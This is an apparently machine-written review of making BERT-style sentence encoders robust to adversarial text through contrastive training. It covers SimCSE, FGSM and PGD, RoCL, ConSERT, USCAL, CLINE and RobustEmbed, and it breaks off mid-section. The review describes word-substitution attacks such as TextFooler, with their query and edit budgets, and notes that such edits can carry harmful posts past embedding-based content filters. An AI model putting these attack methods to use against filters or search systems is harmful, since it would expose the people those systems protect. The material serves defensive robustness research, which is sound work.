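# Making sentence embeddings robust to adversarial text through contrastive training

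## Sentence embeddings, contrastive training and adversarial changes to text

A sentence embedding is a vector, or fixed-length list of numbers, that represents the meaning of a text. A neural network called an encoder computes the vector, and a good encoder gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Search engines, duplicate finders and content filters use these vectors because comparing two of them takes very little computation, while running a large model on every pair of texts takes a great deal. However, these systems rely on the vector alone once it has been computed. If a synonym or typing error shifts the vector far enough, a search engine misses a relevant page or a content filter lets a harmful post through, even though a human reader would see no change in meaning.

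Since about 2020, researchers have tried to build encoders whose vectors change little when the text is adversarially altered. The main approach combines two older techniques. Contrastive learning trains an encoder on pairs of texts that should get nearly the same vector. Adversarial training feeds a model inputs altered to make it fail.

### From text to vector

Most of the encoders in this literature start from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or from its close relative RoBERTa. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector for each token in a table. BERT is a transformer, so it passes these vectors through a stack of layers (12 in the base version), and each layer recomputes every token's vector using information from all the other tokens. The final layer outputs one vector per token, so the number of vectors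 depends on the length of the sentence.

Pooling reduces the token vectors to a single vector. First-token pooling keeps only the vector of a special marker at the start of every input. Mean pooling averages all the token vectors. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) tried both in *Sentence-BERT*, as well as taking the largest value in each coordinate, and made the mean their default.

The usual way to compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity, which measures the angle between them and ignores their lengths:

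$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u^\top v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. BERT can also compare two sentences directly if it receives both at once, but finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences that way takes 49,995,000 runs of the network, about 65 hours on the hardware that Reimers and Gurevych used. Encoding all 10,000 sentences once took about 5 seconds, and the cosine comparisons took about a hundredth of a second more. This speed makes search and clustering over large collections practical. Developers also use embeddings for classification by freezing the encoder and training a small classifier, often logistic regression, on the vectors.

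An off-the-shelf language model gives poor sentence embeddings. The standard check is semantic textual similarity (STS), a family of tests that compare the similarity of two embeddings with human ratings of how alike the two sentences are. Scores are rank correlations multiplied by 100. Reimers and Gurevych found that BERT averaged 29.19 over seven such tests with first-token pooling and 54.81 with mean pooling. Averaging GloVe vectors, an older kind of word vector that ignores context, did better at 61.32. Fine-tuning BERT on sentence pairs labelled for entailment and contradiction raised its score to 74.89.

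### The contrastive loss

A contrastive loss makes the training on pairs explicit. The version that matters here is the one used by Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*. Take a batch of $N$ sentences, and for each sentence $i$ let $h_i$ and $h_i^+$ be the embeddings of its positive pair, meaning two versions that ought to land close together. The loss for sentence $i$ is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h_j^+)/\tau}}$$

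This amounts to picking the partner of $h_i$ from the $N$ candidates in the batch. The wrong candidates are the partners of the other sentences in the batch, so they are called in-batch negatives. They require no extra encoding because the encoder already has to process those sentences. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between candidates.

A small example shows how the temperature $\tau$ affects the loss. Suppose the true partner has similarity 0.9 and two negatives have similarities 0.5 and 0.3. Dividing by $\tau=0.05$ gives exponents of 18, 10 and 6, so the partner gets 99.97% of the total weight and the loss is about 0.0003. If something lowers the partner's similarity to 0.6, its exponent becomes 12, its share falls to about 88%, and the loss rises to about 0.13, nearly 400 times as much. At a temperature of 1, the same drop in similarity raises the loss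 only from 0.80 to 0.97.

The loss depends on the gap between a sentence's similarity to its partner and its similarity to the nearest competitors, so a similarity of 0.9 to the partner does not guarantee a low loss. Once the gap is large, the encoder learns almost nothing more from the pair. An encoder that already handles easy pairs will therefore improve only if training includes harder ones, which adversarial methods can supply.

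### SimCSE and the choice of positive pairs

The formula does not specify how to obtain positive pairs. With images, two crops of one photograph can form a pair because they still show the same thing. Text is harder to alter safely, since deleting or replacing a word may well change what the sentence says. SimCSE, the method of Gao and colleagues, therefore encodes the same unedited sentence twice and uses the two resulting vectors as the positive pair. The vectors differ slightly because of dropout, a common technique against overfitting that randomly switches off some of the network's internal values on each pass, here with a probability of 0.1. Gao and colleagues trained on a million sentences from English Wikipedia. For the base version of BERT they used batches of 64, so each sentence had 63 negatives.

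Dropout pairs worked better than pairs made by editing the text. On the development set of the STS Benchmark, one of the seven tests, they scored 82.5, compared with 77.4 for swapping one word for a synonym and 75.9 for deleting one word. Two control runs showed that the members of a pair need to differ in some way. The score was 71.1 with dropout switched off and 43.6 when both passes used the same dropout mask. In both controls the two members are identical, so the numerator of the loss never changes and training only pushes sentences away from their negatives.

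Gao and colleagues also trained a supervised variant on labelled data, with an entailed sentence as the positive and a contradicting sentence as an extra, deliberately difficult negative. It reached 86.2 on the same set. From the contradictions, the encoder learns to separate sentences that look alike but mean different things, which dropout pairs do not encourage. They also compared temperatures, and the scores agree with the arithmetic above: 86.2 at 0.05, 82.0 at 0.1 and 64.0 at 1. The choice of pooling mattered little after contrastive training. SimCSE's pooling variants differed by less than two points, whereas first-token and mean pooling of raw BERT had differed by about 25 points.

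### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, worked out what a loss of this form rewards. They considered encoders $f$ whose outputs all have length one, so that every text becomes a point on a sphere, and defined two quantities. Alignment is the expected distance between the members of a positive pair:

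$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{pos}}}\,\|f(x)-f(y)\|^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha>0$$

Uniformity measures how evenly the points for randomly drawn texts spread over the sphere:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}=\log\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\,e^{-t\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2},\qquad t>0$$

Lower values are better for both measures. Gao and colleagues set $\alpha$ and $t$ to 2. For vectors of length one, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so a positive pair with a similarity of 0.9 counts as 0.2 in the alignment average, and a pair with a similarity of 0.6 counts as 0.8.

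Neither alignment nor uniformity is useful on its own. An encoder that maps every text to the same point has perfect alignment, and no edit can change its output, but it has the worst possible uniformity (log 1 = 0) and its embeddings carry no information. Any claim that an encoder is robust therefore needs a second measurement to show that it can still distinguish between texts.

Wang and Isola proved that the contrastive loss pursues both aims when negatives are plentiful. As the number of negatives $M$ grows, the loss minus $\log M$ approaches

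$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{pos}}}\big[f(x)^\top f(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{x^-}\,e^{f(x^-)^\top f(x)/\tau}\Big]$$

with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{M}$. Perfect alignment, and only that, minimises the first term. Encoders with perfect uniformity minimise the second, provided any exist. In practice an encoder trained on altered copies of a finite collection cannot have both at once, because perfect alignment puts all the copies of one item on a single point and leaves the rest of the sphere empty.

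Measured this way, raw BERT's embeddings are well aligned but poorly spread, crowding into a narrow cone. SimCSE's gain comes mostly from spreading them out, while the dropout noise keeps alignment from getting worse. Its success on STS is therefore no evidence that it protects against edits. Alignment is an average over the positive pairs used in training, which in SimCSE differ by random noise inside the network. The average doesn't measure how close the embeddings are for pairs that differ by a carefully chosen word.

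### Worst-case changes: FGSM, PGD and the min-max objective

The difference between random and chosen changes is central to adversarial examples, and researchers first studied it closely in images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained it using only a dot product. Suppose a model computes $w^\top x$ and an attacker can change each coordinate of $x$ by at most $\epsilon$. The most harmful perturbation moves each coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight. If the $n$ weights have average magnitude $m$, the output grows by $\epsilon m n$. With 1,000 coordinates, an average magnitude of 0.5 and $\epsilon=0.01$, the output grows by 5, although no coordinate moves by more than 0.01. Random noise of the same size usually changes the output much less, because the contributions from different coordinates mostly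 cancel.

For a neural network the gradient of the loss plays the part of the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once with respect to the input and takes one full step:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ are the model's parameters and $y$ is the correct label. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, such steps drove the error rate of one type of network to 89.4%. When Goodfellow and colleagues mixed FGSM examples into the training, the error rate fell to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same magnitude left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. They also reported that dropout gives no significant protection. Their models were image classifiers, so the dropout result may not carry over to sentence embeddings, but it is a reason to doubt that SimCSE's dropout pairs would do much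 against an attacker.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula, the min-max objective:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches within an allowed set $S$ for the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters to keep that worst-case loss low. In practice, the two alternate, with each training step using examples perturbed by a high-loss $\delta$ found for each one in the batch. A low worst-case loss guarantees a low loss for every perturbation in $S$, but not for perturbations outside it.

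To solve the inner problem better than FGSM does, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient each time, and after every step projects the result back into the allowed region, an operation written $\Pi$:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

A two-coordinate example shows how FGSM and PGD differ. Suppose a perturbation $(\delta_1,\delta_2)$ changes the loss by $3\delta_1-\delta_2-15\delta_2^2$, and neither coordinate may exceed 0.1 in size. The gradient at the start is $(3,-1)$, so FGSM goes straight to $(0.1,-0.1)$. The linear estimate of the gain there is 0.40, but curvature reduces the actual gain to 0.25. PGD with steps of 0.06 first reaches $(0.06,-0.06)$, where the gradient is $(3,\,0.8)$. Because the second component is now positive, the next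 step leads to $(0.12,\,0)$, which the projection cuts back to $(0.10,\,0)$, and the gain is 0.30. A third step would add a little more.

PGD might get stuck at a local maximum of the loss that is well below the highest one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and found that the final losses were close together. They took this as evidence, though not proof, that an attacker who has only gradients will rarely do much better than PGD. Against the strongest attacks in their tests, the trained networks still classified more than 89% of MNIST digits correctly, but only 46% of the images in CIFAR10, a harder set of small colour photographs.

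### Why text is different

A small number such as 0.007 can be added to a pixel's value but not to a word, because text is a sequence of discrete items. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) therefore perturbed the word vectors that the network looks up. They concatenated the vectors of a text and bounded the $\ell_2$ norm of the whole perturbation, whereas FGSM bounds each coordinate. Under that bound, the best single step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length $\epsilon$. In the example above, with $\epsilon=0.1$, it would be about $(0.095,-0.032)$. They also normalised the word vectors, because the network could otherwise have made them so large that any perturbation of fixed size became negligible.

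This is an embedding-space perturbation. Finding it takes little computation because gradients give its direction, and training with it improved ordinary accuracy. On film reviews, the error rate fell from 7.39% to 5.91% with a variant that replaces the correct label with the model's own prediction on the clean text, and so can learn from unlabelled texts. For contrastive training, *RobustEmbed* (Rafiei Asl, Blanco and Takabi, 2023) similarly replaces $L$ with the contrastive loss, so that the inner step looks for the perturbation that moves a sentence furthest from its own partner relative to the negatives.

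Miyato and colleagues wrote that their method was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because a perturbed vector corresponds to no word and an attacker has no access to the layer where the perturbation is added. They offered it only as a way to make classifiers more stable.

A text attack has to produce text that someone could type. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, state the conditions for a classifier $f$, a text $x$ with correct label $y$, and an altered text $x'$:

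$$f(x')\neq y,\qquad \mathrm{Sim}(x,x')\geq\varepsilon_{\min}$$

The attack must cause an error, and the new text must stay close in meaning to the old one. A typical attack ranks the words by how much they matter to the prediction, then tries replacements for the important ones and keeps those that harm the prediction most. Without limits, this search may change every word, so Li and colleagues allowed at most 50 candidate substitutes per word, at most 50 queries to the model per word of text, and changes to at most 30% of the words in a news item or 10% in a film review. The average news item has 44 words, so an attack could change about 13 of them and make up to 2,200 queries.

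Automated attacks usually check that a substitution preserves meaning by computing $\mathrm{Sim}$ with the Universal Sentence Encoder, and accept it if the cosine similarity is at least 0.84. This check is weak because it relies on an embedding model, while the experiment tests whether edits can fool models of this general type. Some of the "successful" attacks in the literature may be texts that a human reader would also label differently from the original.

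Embedding-space perturbations and edits to the text produce different sets of inputs. Embedding-space training protects a small ball around each text's token vectors, and nearly all the points in that ball correspond to no actual text. Swapping a word leaves most of the looked-up vectors unchanged but moves one to another word's position, which may lie well outside the ball. A misspelling often makes the tokenizer split the word into more pieces, so the input has more vectors than before, and no $\delta$ added to the original ones can reproduce it.

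### Counting successful attacks

Tests often report two measures. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed. This rate depends on whether texts that the model already misclassified count as attempts. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) and *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) both divide by the number of texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, so that accuracy on unaltered text does not distort the comparison.

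Say a model classifies 900 of 1,000 texts correctly and an attack flips 675 of those. The success rate is 675 out of 900, or 75%. The 225 survivors make an accuracy under attack of 22.5%. In general

$$\text{accuracy under attack}=\text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate})$$

It helps to look at both figures. A model with a clean accuracy of 60% and an attack success rate of 70% looks more robust than the one in the example, but it gets only 18% of the texts right under attack. Both figures also depend on the attack and its limits. Allowing more substitutes or more queries would raise the success rate against the same model.

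In an early study, Li and colleagues measured how much embedding-space training helps against real edits. They ran three automated attacks on BERT news classifiers. One classifier had ordinary training, one had PGD training on its word vectors, and one had attacked texts added to its training data. All three had clean accuracy between 94.4% and 94.7%.

| Attack success rate (%) | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
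|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.6 | 75.0 | 71.0 |
| PGD on word vectors | 73.9 | 71.9 | 58.5 |
| Attacked texts added to the training data | 58.9 | 53.9 | 54.5 |

Miyato and colleagues slightly understated how much protection perturbing vectors could give. It gave some protection against real substitutions without reducing accuracy on clean text, but most attacks still succeeded, and training on actual edits worked better in every comparison. The small size of the region searched for perturbations appears to be part of the reason. When Li and colleagues let FreeLB, a related gradient-based method, search a larger region around each text, it did better on both clean and attacked texts, and under TextFooler it beat the best earlier defence by 13.6% in accuracy.

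These were classifiers, each trained for one task with labels. A general-purpose encoder is harder to make robust, because its makers do not know what people will build on it. Robustness gained in training must first carry over to real edits. *RobustSentEmbed* (Rafiei Asl, Panzade and colleagues, 2024), for example, perturbed vectors during training and then tested the encoder on real word substitutions. Robustness must also carry over from the encoder to the system around it. If an edit lowers a passage's similarity to a query from 0.90 to 0.85, the passage still ranks first when its nearest rival scores 0.50, but loses first place when the rival scores 0.87. The cases that follow test whether stability under small numerical changes in training protects an encoder against edits that people can really make, and whether that protection extends to the search engine, fact-checker or filter that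 depends on it.

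## The first adversarial contrastive encoders, 2020 to 2022

Mądry and colleagues' method of adversarial training needs labels, because it trains on perturbations chosen to increase the loss on the correct label as much as possible. Contrastive training on raw images or text has no labels, so Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, chose image perturbations that increase the contrastive loss instead.

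### RoCL: a perturbed image as a positive

Kim and colleagues' method, Robust Contrastive Learning (RoCL), builds on SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method for images. SimCLR crops, flips or recolours each photograph twice at random. The two versions form a positive pair, and the other photographs in the batch provide the negatives. RoCL then runs PGD on one of the two versions, changing its pixels within a small limit to raise the contrastive loss, so that the encoder tends to mistake the photograph for a different one.

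The perturbed image then joins the positives. If $z$ and $z'$ are the vectors of the two versions and $z^{\text{adv}}$ is the vector of the perturbed one, the main term of the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z')/\tau}+e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z^{\text{adv}})/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z')/\tau}+e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z^{\text{adv}})/\tau}+\sum_{\text{neg}}e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z_{\text{neg}})/\tau}}$$

Because the numerator is a sum, a high similarity between $z$ and $z'$ can keep this term low even if $z^{\text{adv}}$ is far from $z$. Kim and colleagues add a second, weighted term that applies the ordinary contrastive loss to $z^{\text{adv}}$ and $z'$ alone, which penalizes distance between them.

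"Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning" measured the robustness of its RoCL encoder by freezing it, training a linear classifier on its output with labelled images, and attacking the two together. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. On CIFAR-10, RoCL classified 40.27% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 0.63% for plain SimCLR. Two supervised methods, PGD training and TRADES, reached 44.50% and 48.01%. RoCL therefore came close to supervised defences without using labels to train the encoder. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 83.71%, compared with 91.25% for SimCLR.

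The gain shrank when the encoder was applied to a different dataset. Kim and colleagues trained RoCL on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and then fitted a classifier for CIFAR-10 on top. Accuracy under attack was 18.62%, less than half that of the encoder trained on CIFAR-10, although accuracy on clean images fell only to 73.93%. This matters for sentence encoders because people mostly use them on texts that were not in the training data.

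### Why contrastive encoders are easier to attack

Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) found in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* that self-supervised contrastive training made image networks less robust than conventional supervised training. Some researchers had hoped that self-supervised training would improve robustness even without adversarial examples. The team trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with each method, using closely matched image alterations and 1,000 passes through the data, and attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. With pixel changes of at most 1/255, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 13.7% for the self-supervised contrastive network and from 95.4% to 18.6% for the conventional classifier. A contrastive network that used labels to choose its pairs fell from 95.5% to 24.3%. At 8/255 the self-supervised network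 and the conventional classifier both scored zero, so the difference between them shows only under weak attacks.

Gupta and colleagues blame false negatives. Without labels, the contrastive loss pushes a photograph of a cat away from every other photograph in the batch, including those of other cats. This spreads the images evenly over the sphere, the uniformity that Wang and Isola described, and leaves many of them close to the border of a neighbouring class, where a small perturbation can move them across it. Consistent with this, the average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the distance within a class after training with labels, but only 1.19 times after training without them.

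Comparisons on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, also fit the explanation. Under a very weak attack, accuracy was 4.41% for SimCLR, 16.16% for a supervised network, and 17.34% for BYOL, a self-supervised method without negatives. BYOL also differs from SimCLR in other ways, so an experiment in which Gupta and colleagues changed only the negatives is better evidence. They dropped any negative whose similarity to the image exceeded a threshold, which they lowered as the encoder improved. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under the 1/255 attack from 13.7% to 19.3%, closing about half the gap in accuracy with the network that had labelled pairs. The same change raised RoCL's accuracy under an 8/255 attack from 40.8% to 43.1%.

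Later image studies found similar problems. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) also connects the vulnerability to false negatives. *Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training* (2023) reviews the field and reports that other groups found that simply combining self-supervised and adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images.

The explanation applies to some text tasks more than others. In CIFAR-10, about a tenth of the negatives belong to the same class as the image. A random batch of 64 Wikipedia sentences will rarely contain two paraphrases, so false negatives should do little harm to similarity scores. But if someone trains the encoder on a balanced set of reviews and later uses the embeddings to classify reviews as positive or negative, around half of each review's contrastive negatives would share its label. The 2021 papers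 on text methods did not test this.

### ConSERT and ATCL: perturbations from another task's loss

*ConSERT* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2021) includes four ways of producing two versions of a sentence, all of which operate on the vectors that BERT looks up for the tokens. Three of them shuffle the order of the tokens, erase tokens or whole coordinates of their vectors, and apply dropout to the vectors. The fourth is adversarial. It computes the gradient of a supervised loss and adds a perturbation along it. The loss comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

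The adversarial perturbation needs labelled sentence pairs, so ConSERT's main, unsupervised version cannot use it. With BERT-base, that version averaged 72.74 on the seven STS tests, up from 53.86 for raw BERT. Yan and colleagues tried 25 combinations of alterations in this setting, none of which included the adversarial perturbation, and found that shuffling with coordinate erasure worked best. When they also trained on labelled pairs, the score was 77.12, compared with 74.24 for their own rerun of Sentence-BERT. That difference combines the effects of the contrastive loss and the alterations, so it does not isolate the effect of the adversarial perturbation. Yan and colleagues use "robustness" to mean that the method still works with only 1,000 training texts.

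Rim, Heo and Choi (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Contrastive Learning in NLP*, also took the gradient from the task loss of a language model or a translation system. Their method, ATCL, perturbs the vector of one randomly chosen whole word in each sentence. (The printed formula subtracts the gradient of the cost, which would make the task easier, but this is presumably a slip, since the text describes an adversarial step.) A contrastive loss then pulls the network's internal vector for the perturbed word towards the vector for the original word, and away from 5, 10 or 20 vectors sampled from the batch.

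ATCL does not produce sentence embeddings, and Rim and colleagues evaluated it on language modeling and translation. On the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, ATCL with ten negatives lowered the language model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word, from 36.13 to 29.08. With 20 negatives, perplexity was 36.85, slightly worse than without ATCL. In translation, the best setting gained about one point or less on BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation, and from French to English the perturbation without the contrastive loss did better.

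### USCAL: attacking the contrastive loss on text

USCAL (unsupervised contrastive adversarial learning) is the closest of these text methods to RoCL. *Simple Contrastive Representation Adversarial Learning for NLP Tasks* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) starts with SimCSE and uses SimCSE's loss to find the perturbation. Let $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ be the token vectors of sentence $i$ under two dropout masks. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ct}}(x^{(p)},x^{(q)})$ be SimCSE's contrastive loss when the encoder must match version $p$ of a sentence to version $q$ of the same sentence, chosen from the $q$ versions of all sentences in the batch.

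The encoder first computes this loss for the two dropout versions. The gradient with respect to the token vectors of the first version then gives the perturbation, in a single step of length $\epsilon$:

$$x_i^{\text{adv}}=x_i^{(1)}+\epsilon\,\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|_2},\qquad g_i=\nabla_{x_i^{(1)}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ct}}(x^{(1)},x^{(2)})$$

This is the scaled step that Miyato and colleagues used for classifiers, with the contrastive loss in place of the label loss. The encoder processes the perturbed vectors as a third version of the sentence, and training minimises

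$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{USCAL}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ct}}(x^{(1)},x^{(2)})+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ct}}(x^{(1)},x^{\text{adv}})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the adversarial term. Taken literally, the formula also uses the perturbed versions of the other sentences as negatives in that term. Each training step costs more than in SimCSE, since it needs a third encoding and an additional gradient computation. In return, the adversarial term can keep supplying hard pairs after the dropout pairs have become too easy to teach the encoder much.

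Miao and colleagues compared USCAL with SimCSE on the seven STS tests. With BERT-base, USCAL averaged 77.29 and SimCSE averaged 75.54. With RoBERTa-base, USCAL's lead was smaller, at 77.33 to 76.50. Its lead with BERT-base ranged from 3.7 points on the 2014 test to 0.3 on the 2016 test.

### CLINE: small edits that change the meaning

In SimCSE and USCAL the negatives are unrelated sentences, so training barely penalizes an encoder for ignoring the difference between "fictional" and "real-life". *CLINE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) showed that training against perturbations can make models worse at detecting such changes in meaning. It compared ordinary classifiers with ones trained by FreeLB, the gradient-based method that had done well in the tests of Li and colleagues. On natural language inference, FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy on adversarially edited texts from 48.6% to 56.1%, but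 lowered it from 73.0% to 71.4% on contrast sets, where people had made small edits that change the correct answer. RoBERTa showed the same pattern with smaller drops in accuracy.

CLINE changes real words and uses no gradient to choose them, so there is no loss that its edits maximise. For each sentence, a program makes one copy in which it replaces about 40% of the tokens, using synonyms, broader terms and other grammatical forms from WordNet, a database of word relations. In another copy it replaces about 20% of the tokens with antonyms or random words. The copy with similar words serves as the positive and the other copy as the only negative. If $h$, $h_{\text{syn}}$ and $h_{\text{ant}}$ are the sentence vectors, the contrastive loss is

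$$-\log\frac{e^{h^\top h_{\text{syn}}}}{e^{h^\top h_{\text{syn}}}+e^{h^\top h_{\text{ant}}}}$$

An encoder that gave the original, the positive and the negative the same vector would have a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. To lower the loss further, it has to place the original closer to the positive than to the negative, so it must learn which small changes alter the meaning. Wang and colleagues continued training RoBERTa on this contrastive task and two word-level tasks, predicting hidden words and detecting replaced ones.

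They then fine-tuned the model on several classification tasks and measured how often it got both an original text and its contrast version right. On PERSPECTRUM, where the task is to tell whether a statement supports or opposes a claim, this rate rose from 65.0% to 72.2%. When they replaced the edited negatives with random sentences, the rate was only 65.9%, so nearly all of the gain depended on the edited negatives.

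The evidence for the embeddings themselves is weaker. Wang and colleagues took 9,626 sentences from film reviews, made one copy of each with a synonym and one with an antonym, and checked which copy lay closer to the original. With mean pooling, BERT placed the synonym copy closer in 45.2% of cases at its best layer. CLINE training raised this to 59.2% when it started from BERT, but only from 42.5% to 42.8% when it started from RoBERTa. Much of CLINE's benefit on RoBERTa therefore seems to appear only after fine-tuning with labels, which users of a frozen encoder don't do. The test may also overstate CLINE's benefit, because its edits came from WordNet, like those used in training.

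### Clean tests and attack tests

None of the four text studies ran a live text attack on frozen sentence embeddings.

| Method | Change to the input | Loss that the change raises | Clean tests | Attack tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConSERT | Gradient step on token vectors | Labelled inference loss | STS | None |
| ATCL | Gradient step on one word's vector | Language-model or translation loss | Perplexity, BLEU | Perturbed word vectors |
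| USCAL | Gradient step on token vectors | Contrastive loss | STS | None |
| CLINE | Word replacements | None | Classification, contrast sets, synonym/antonym triples | Stored TextFooler texts |

ConSERT and USCAL used the perturbation as data augmentation, to give the encoder a harder positive pair. USCAL's higher STS scores are evidence that harder pairs can improve embeddings of ordinary text. Those scores don't measure how far a substituted word moves the vector.

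Miao and colleagues claim robustness, but they tested it on SCAL, a supervised relative of USCAL whose perturbations raise the loss on labels. They used ANLI, a set of inference problems that people wrote to fool language models. Without training on ANLI, SCAL with BERT scored 32.4%, compared with 28.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison, but guessing among the three labels would score about 33%. With RoBERTa, SCAL scored 36.3% and the best earlier method scored 36.2%. Rafiei Asl and colleagues later attacked USCAL's embeddings as a baseline for RobustSentEmbed.

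Rim and colleagues perturbed a word's vector as they had during training, then let the language model complete the sentence. The completions had an average perplexity of 8.77 with ATCL and 10.12 without it. The lower perplexity shows some resistance to the kind of perturbation used in training, but the experiment did not test edits to the text.

CLINE was the only one of the four tested on text with altered words. Wang and colleagues used stored texts from TextFooler, on which CLINE improved RoBERTa's accuracy by 0.3 to 0.8 points across four datasets. FreeLB alone improved it by 1.3 to 3.0 points. Stored texts are also an easier test than a live attack, which tailors its substitutions to the model it is attacking.

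## RobustEmbed and RobustSentEmbed, how the training works

RobustEmbed (Rafiei Asl et al., 2023) is similar in design to USCAL. It trains a BERT or RoBERTa encoder on unlabelled sentences. In each training step, it searches for a small change to the token vectors that raises the contrastive loss, then trains the encoder to give the changed sentence nearly the same embedding as the original. USCAL searches with a single gradient step, while RobustEmbed takes several steps of two kinds and averages the results. RobustSentEmbed (2024) keeps this procedure and adds a separate perturbation for each token and a second training task in which a helper network has to identify replaced words.

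### The search for a perturbation

A RobustEmbed training step starts with a batch of sentences. As in SimCSE, the encoder processes every sentence under two dropout masks, which gives two slightly different sets of token vectors, $X$ and $X^+$. The algorithm then draws a small random perturbation $\delta$ from a normal distribution, adds it to $X$, and computes the gradient of the contrastive loss with respect to $\delta$:

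$$g(\delta)=\nabla_\delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}\big(X+\delta,\{X^+\}\big)$$

Moving $\delta$ along this gradient makes the sentence harder to match to its own second version.

Two perturbations grow out of the random start:

$$\delta_{\text{pgd}}\leftarrow\Pi_{\|\delta\|_P\leq\epsilon}\Big(\delta_{\text{pgd}}+\alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_{\text{pgd}})}{\|g(\delta_{\text{pgd}})\|_P}\Big)$$

$$\delta_{\text{fgsm}}\leftarrow\Pi_{\|\delta\|_P\leq\epsilon}\Big(\delta_{\text{fgsm}}+\beta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(g(\delta_{\text{fgsm}})\big)\Big)$$

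The first rule divides the gradient by its norm and takes a step of size $\alpha$. The second keeps only the sign of each gradient coordinate and takes a step of size $\beta$. The projection $\Pi$ keeps both perturbations within the radius $\epsilon$. Rafiei Asl and colleagues call the first rule $K$-step PGD and the second $T$-step FGSM, and they use five steps of each.

The names can be misleading because FGSM was originally a single step, and the repeated, projected sign step in the second rule is what Mądry and colleagues called PGD. The first rule is closer to the scaled gradient step that Miyato and colleagues used for text classifiers.

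In 2023, Rafiei Asl and colleagues wrote that the two procedures are "mathematically equivalent" under the 2-norm and the max-norm, and differ mainly in step size and number of steps. However, they can also move in different directions. For the gradient $(3,1)$, the sign rule moves in the direction $(1,1)$. The first rule divides the gradient by its norm, which gives $(1,\,0.33)$ under the max-norm, 3, and $(0.95,\,0.32)$ under the 2-norm, $\sqrt{10}$. Neither is a multiple of $(1,1)$, so changing the step size can't make the rules match. They point the same way only if all the nonzero coordinates of the gradient have the same size. In his 2024 dissertation, *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the NLP Domain*, Rafiei Asl replaced "equivalent" with "analogous", which is easier to defend.

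The difference grows with the number of coordinates. BERT-base uses 768 numbers per token, so a 20-token sentence has 15,360 coordinates. The sign rule moves nearly all of them by the full step. Under the max-norm, which Rafiei Asl and colleagues chose, the first rule moves only the coordinate with the steepest gradient by the full step and the rest in proportion to their gradients.

### Mixing the two perturbations

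The final perturbation is a weighted average:

$$\delta_{\text{final}}=\rho\,\delta_{\text{pgd}}+(1-\rho)\,\delta_{\text{fgsm}}$$

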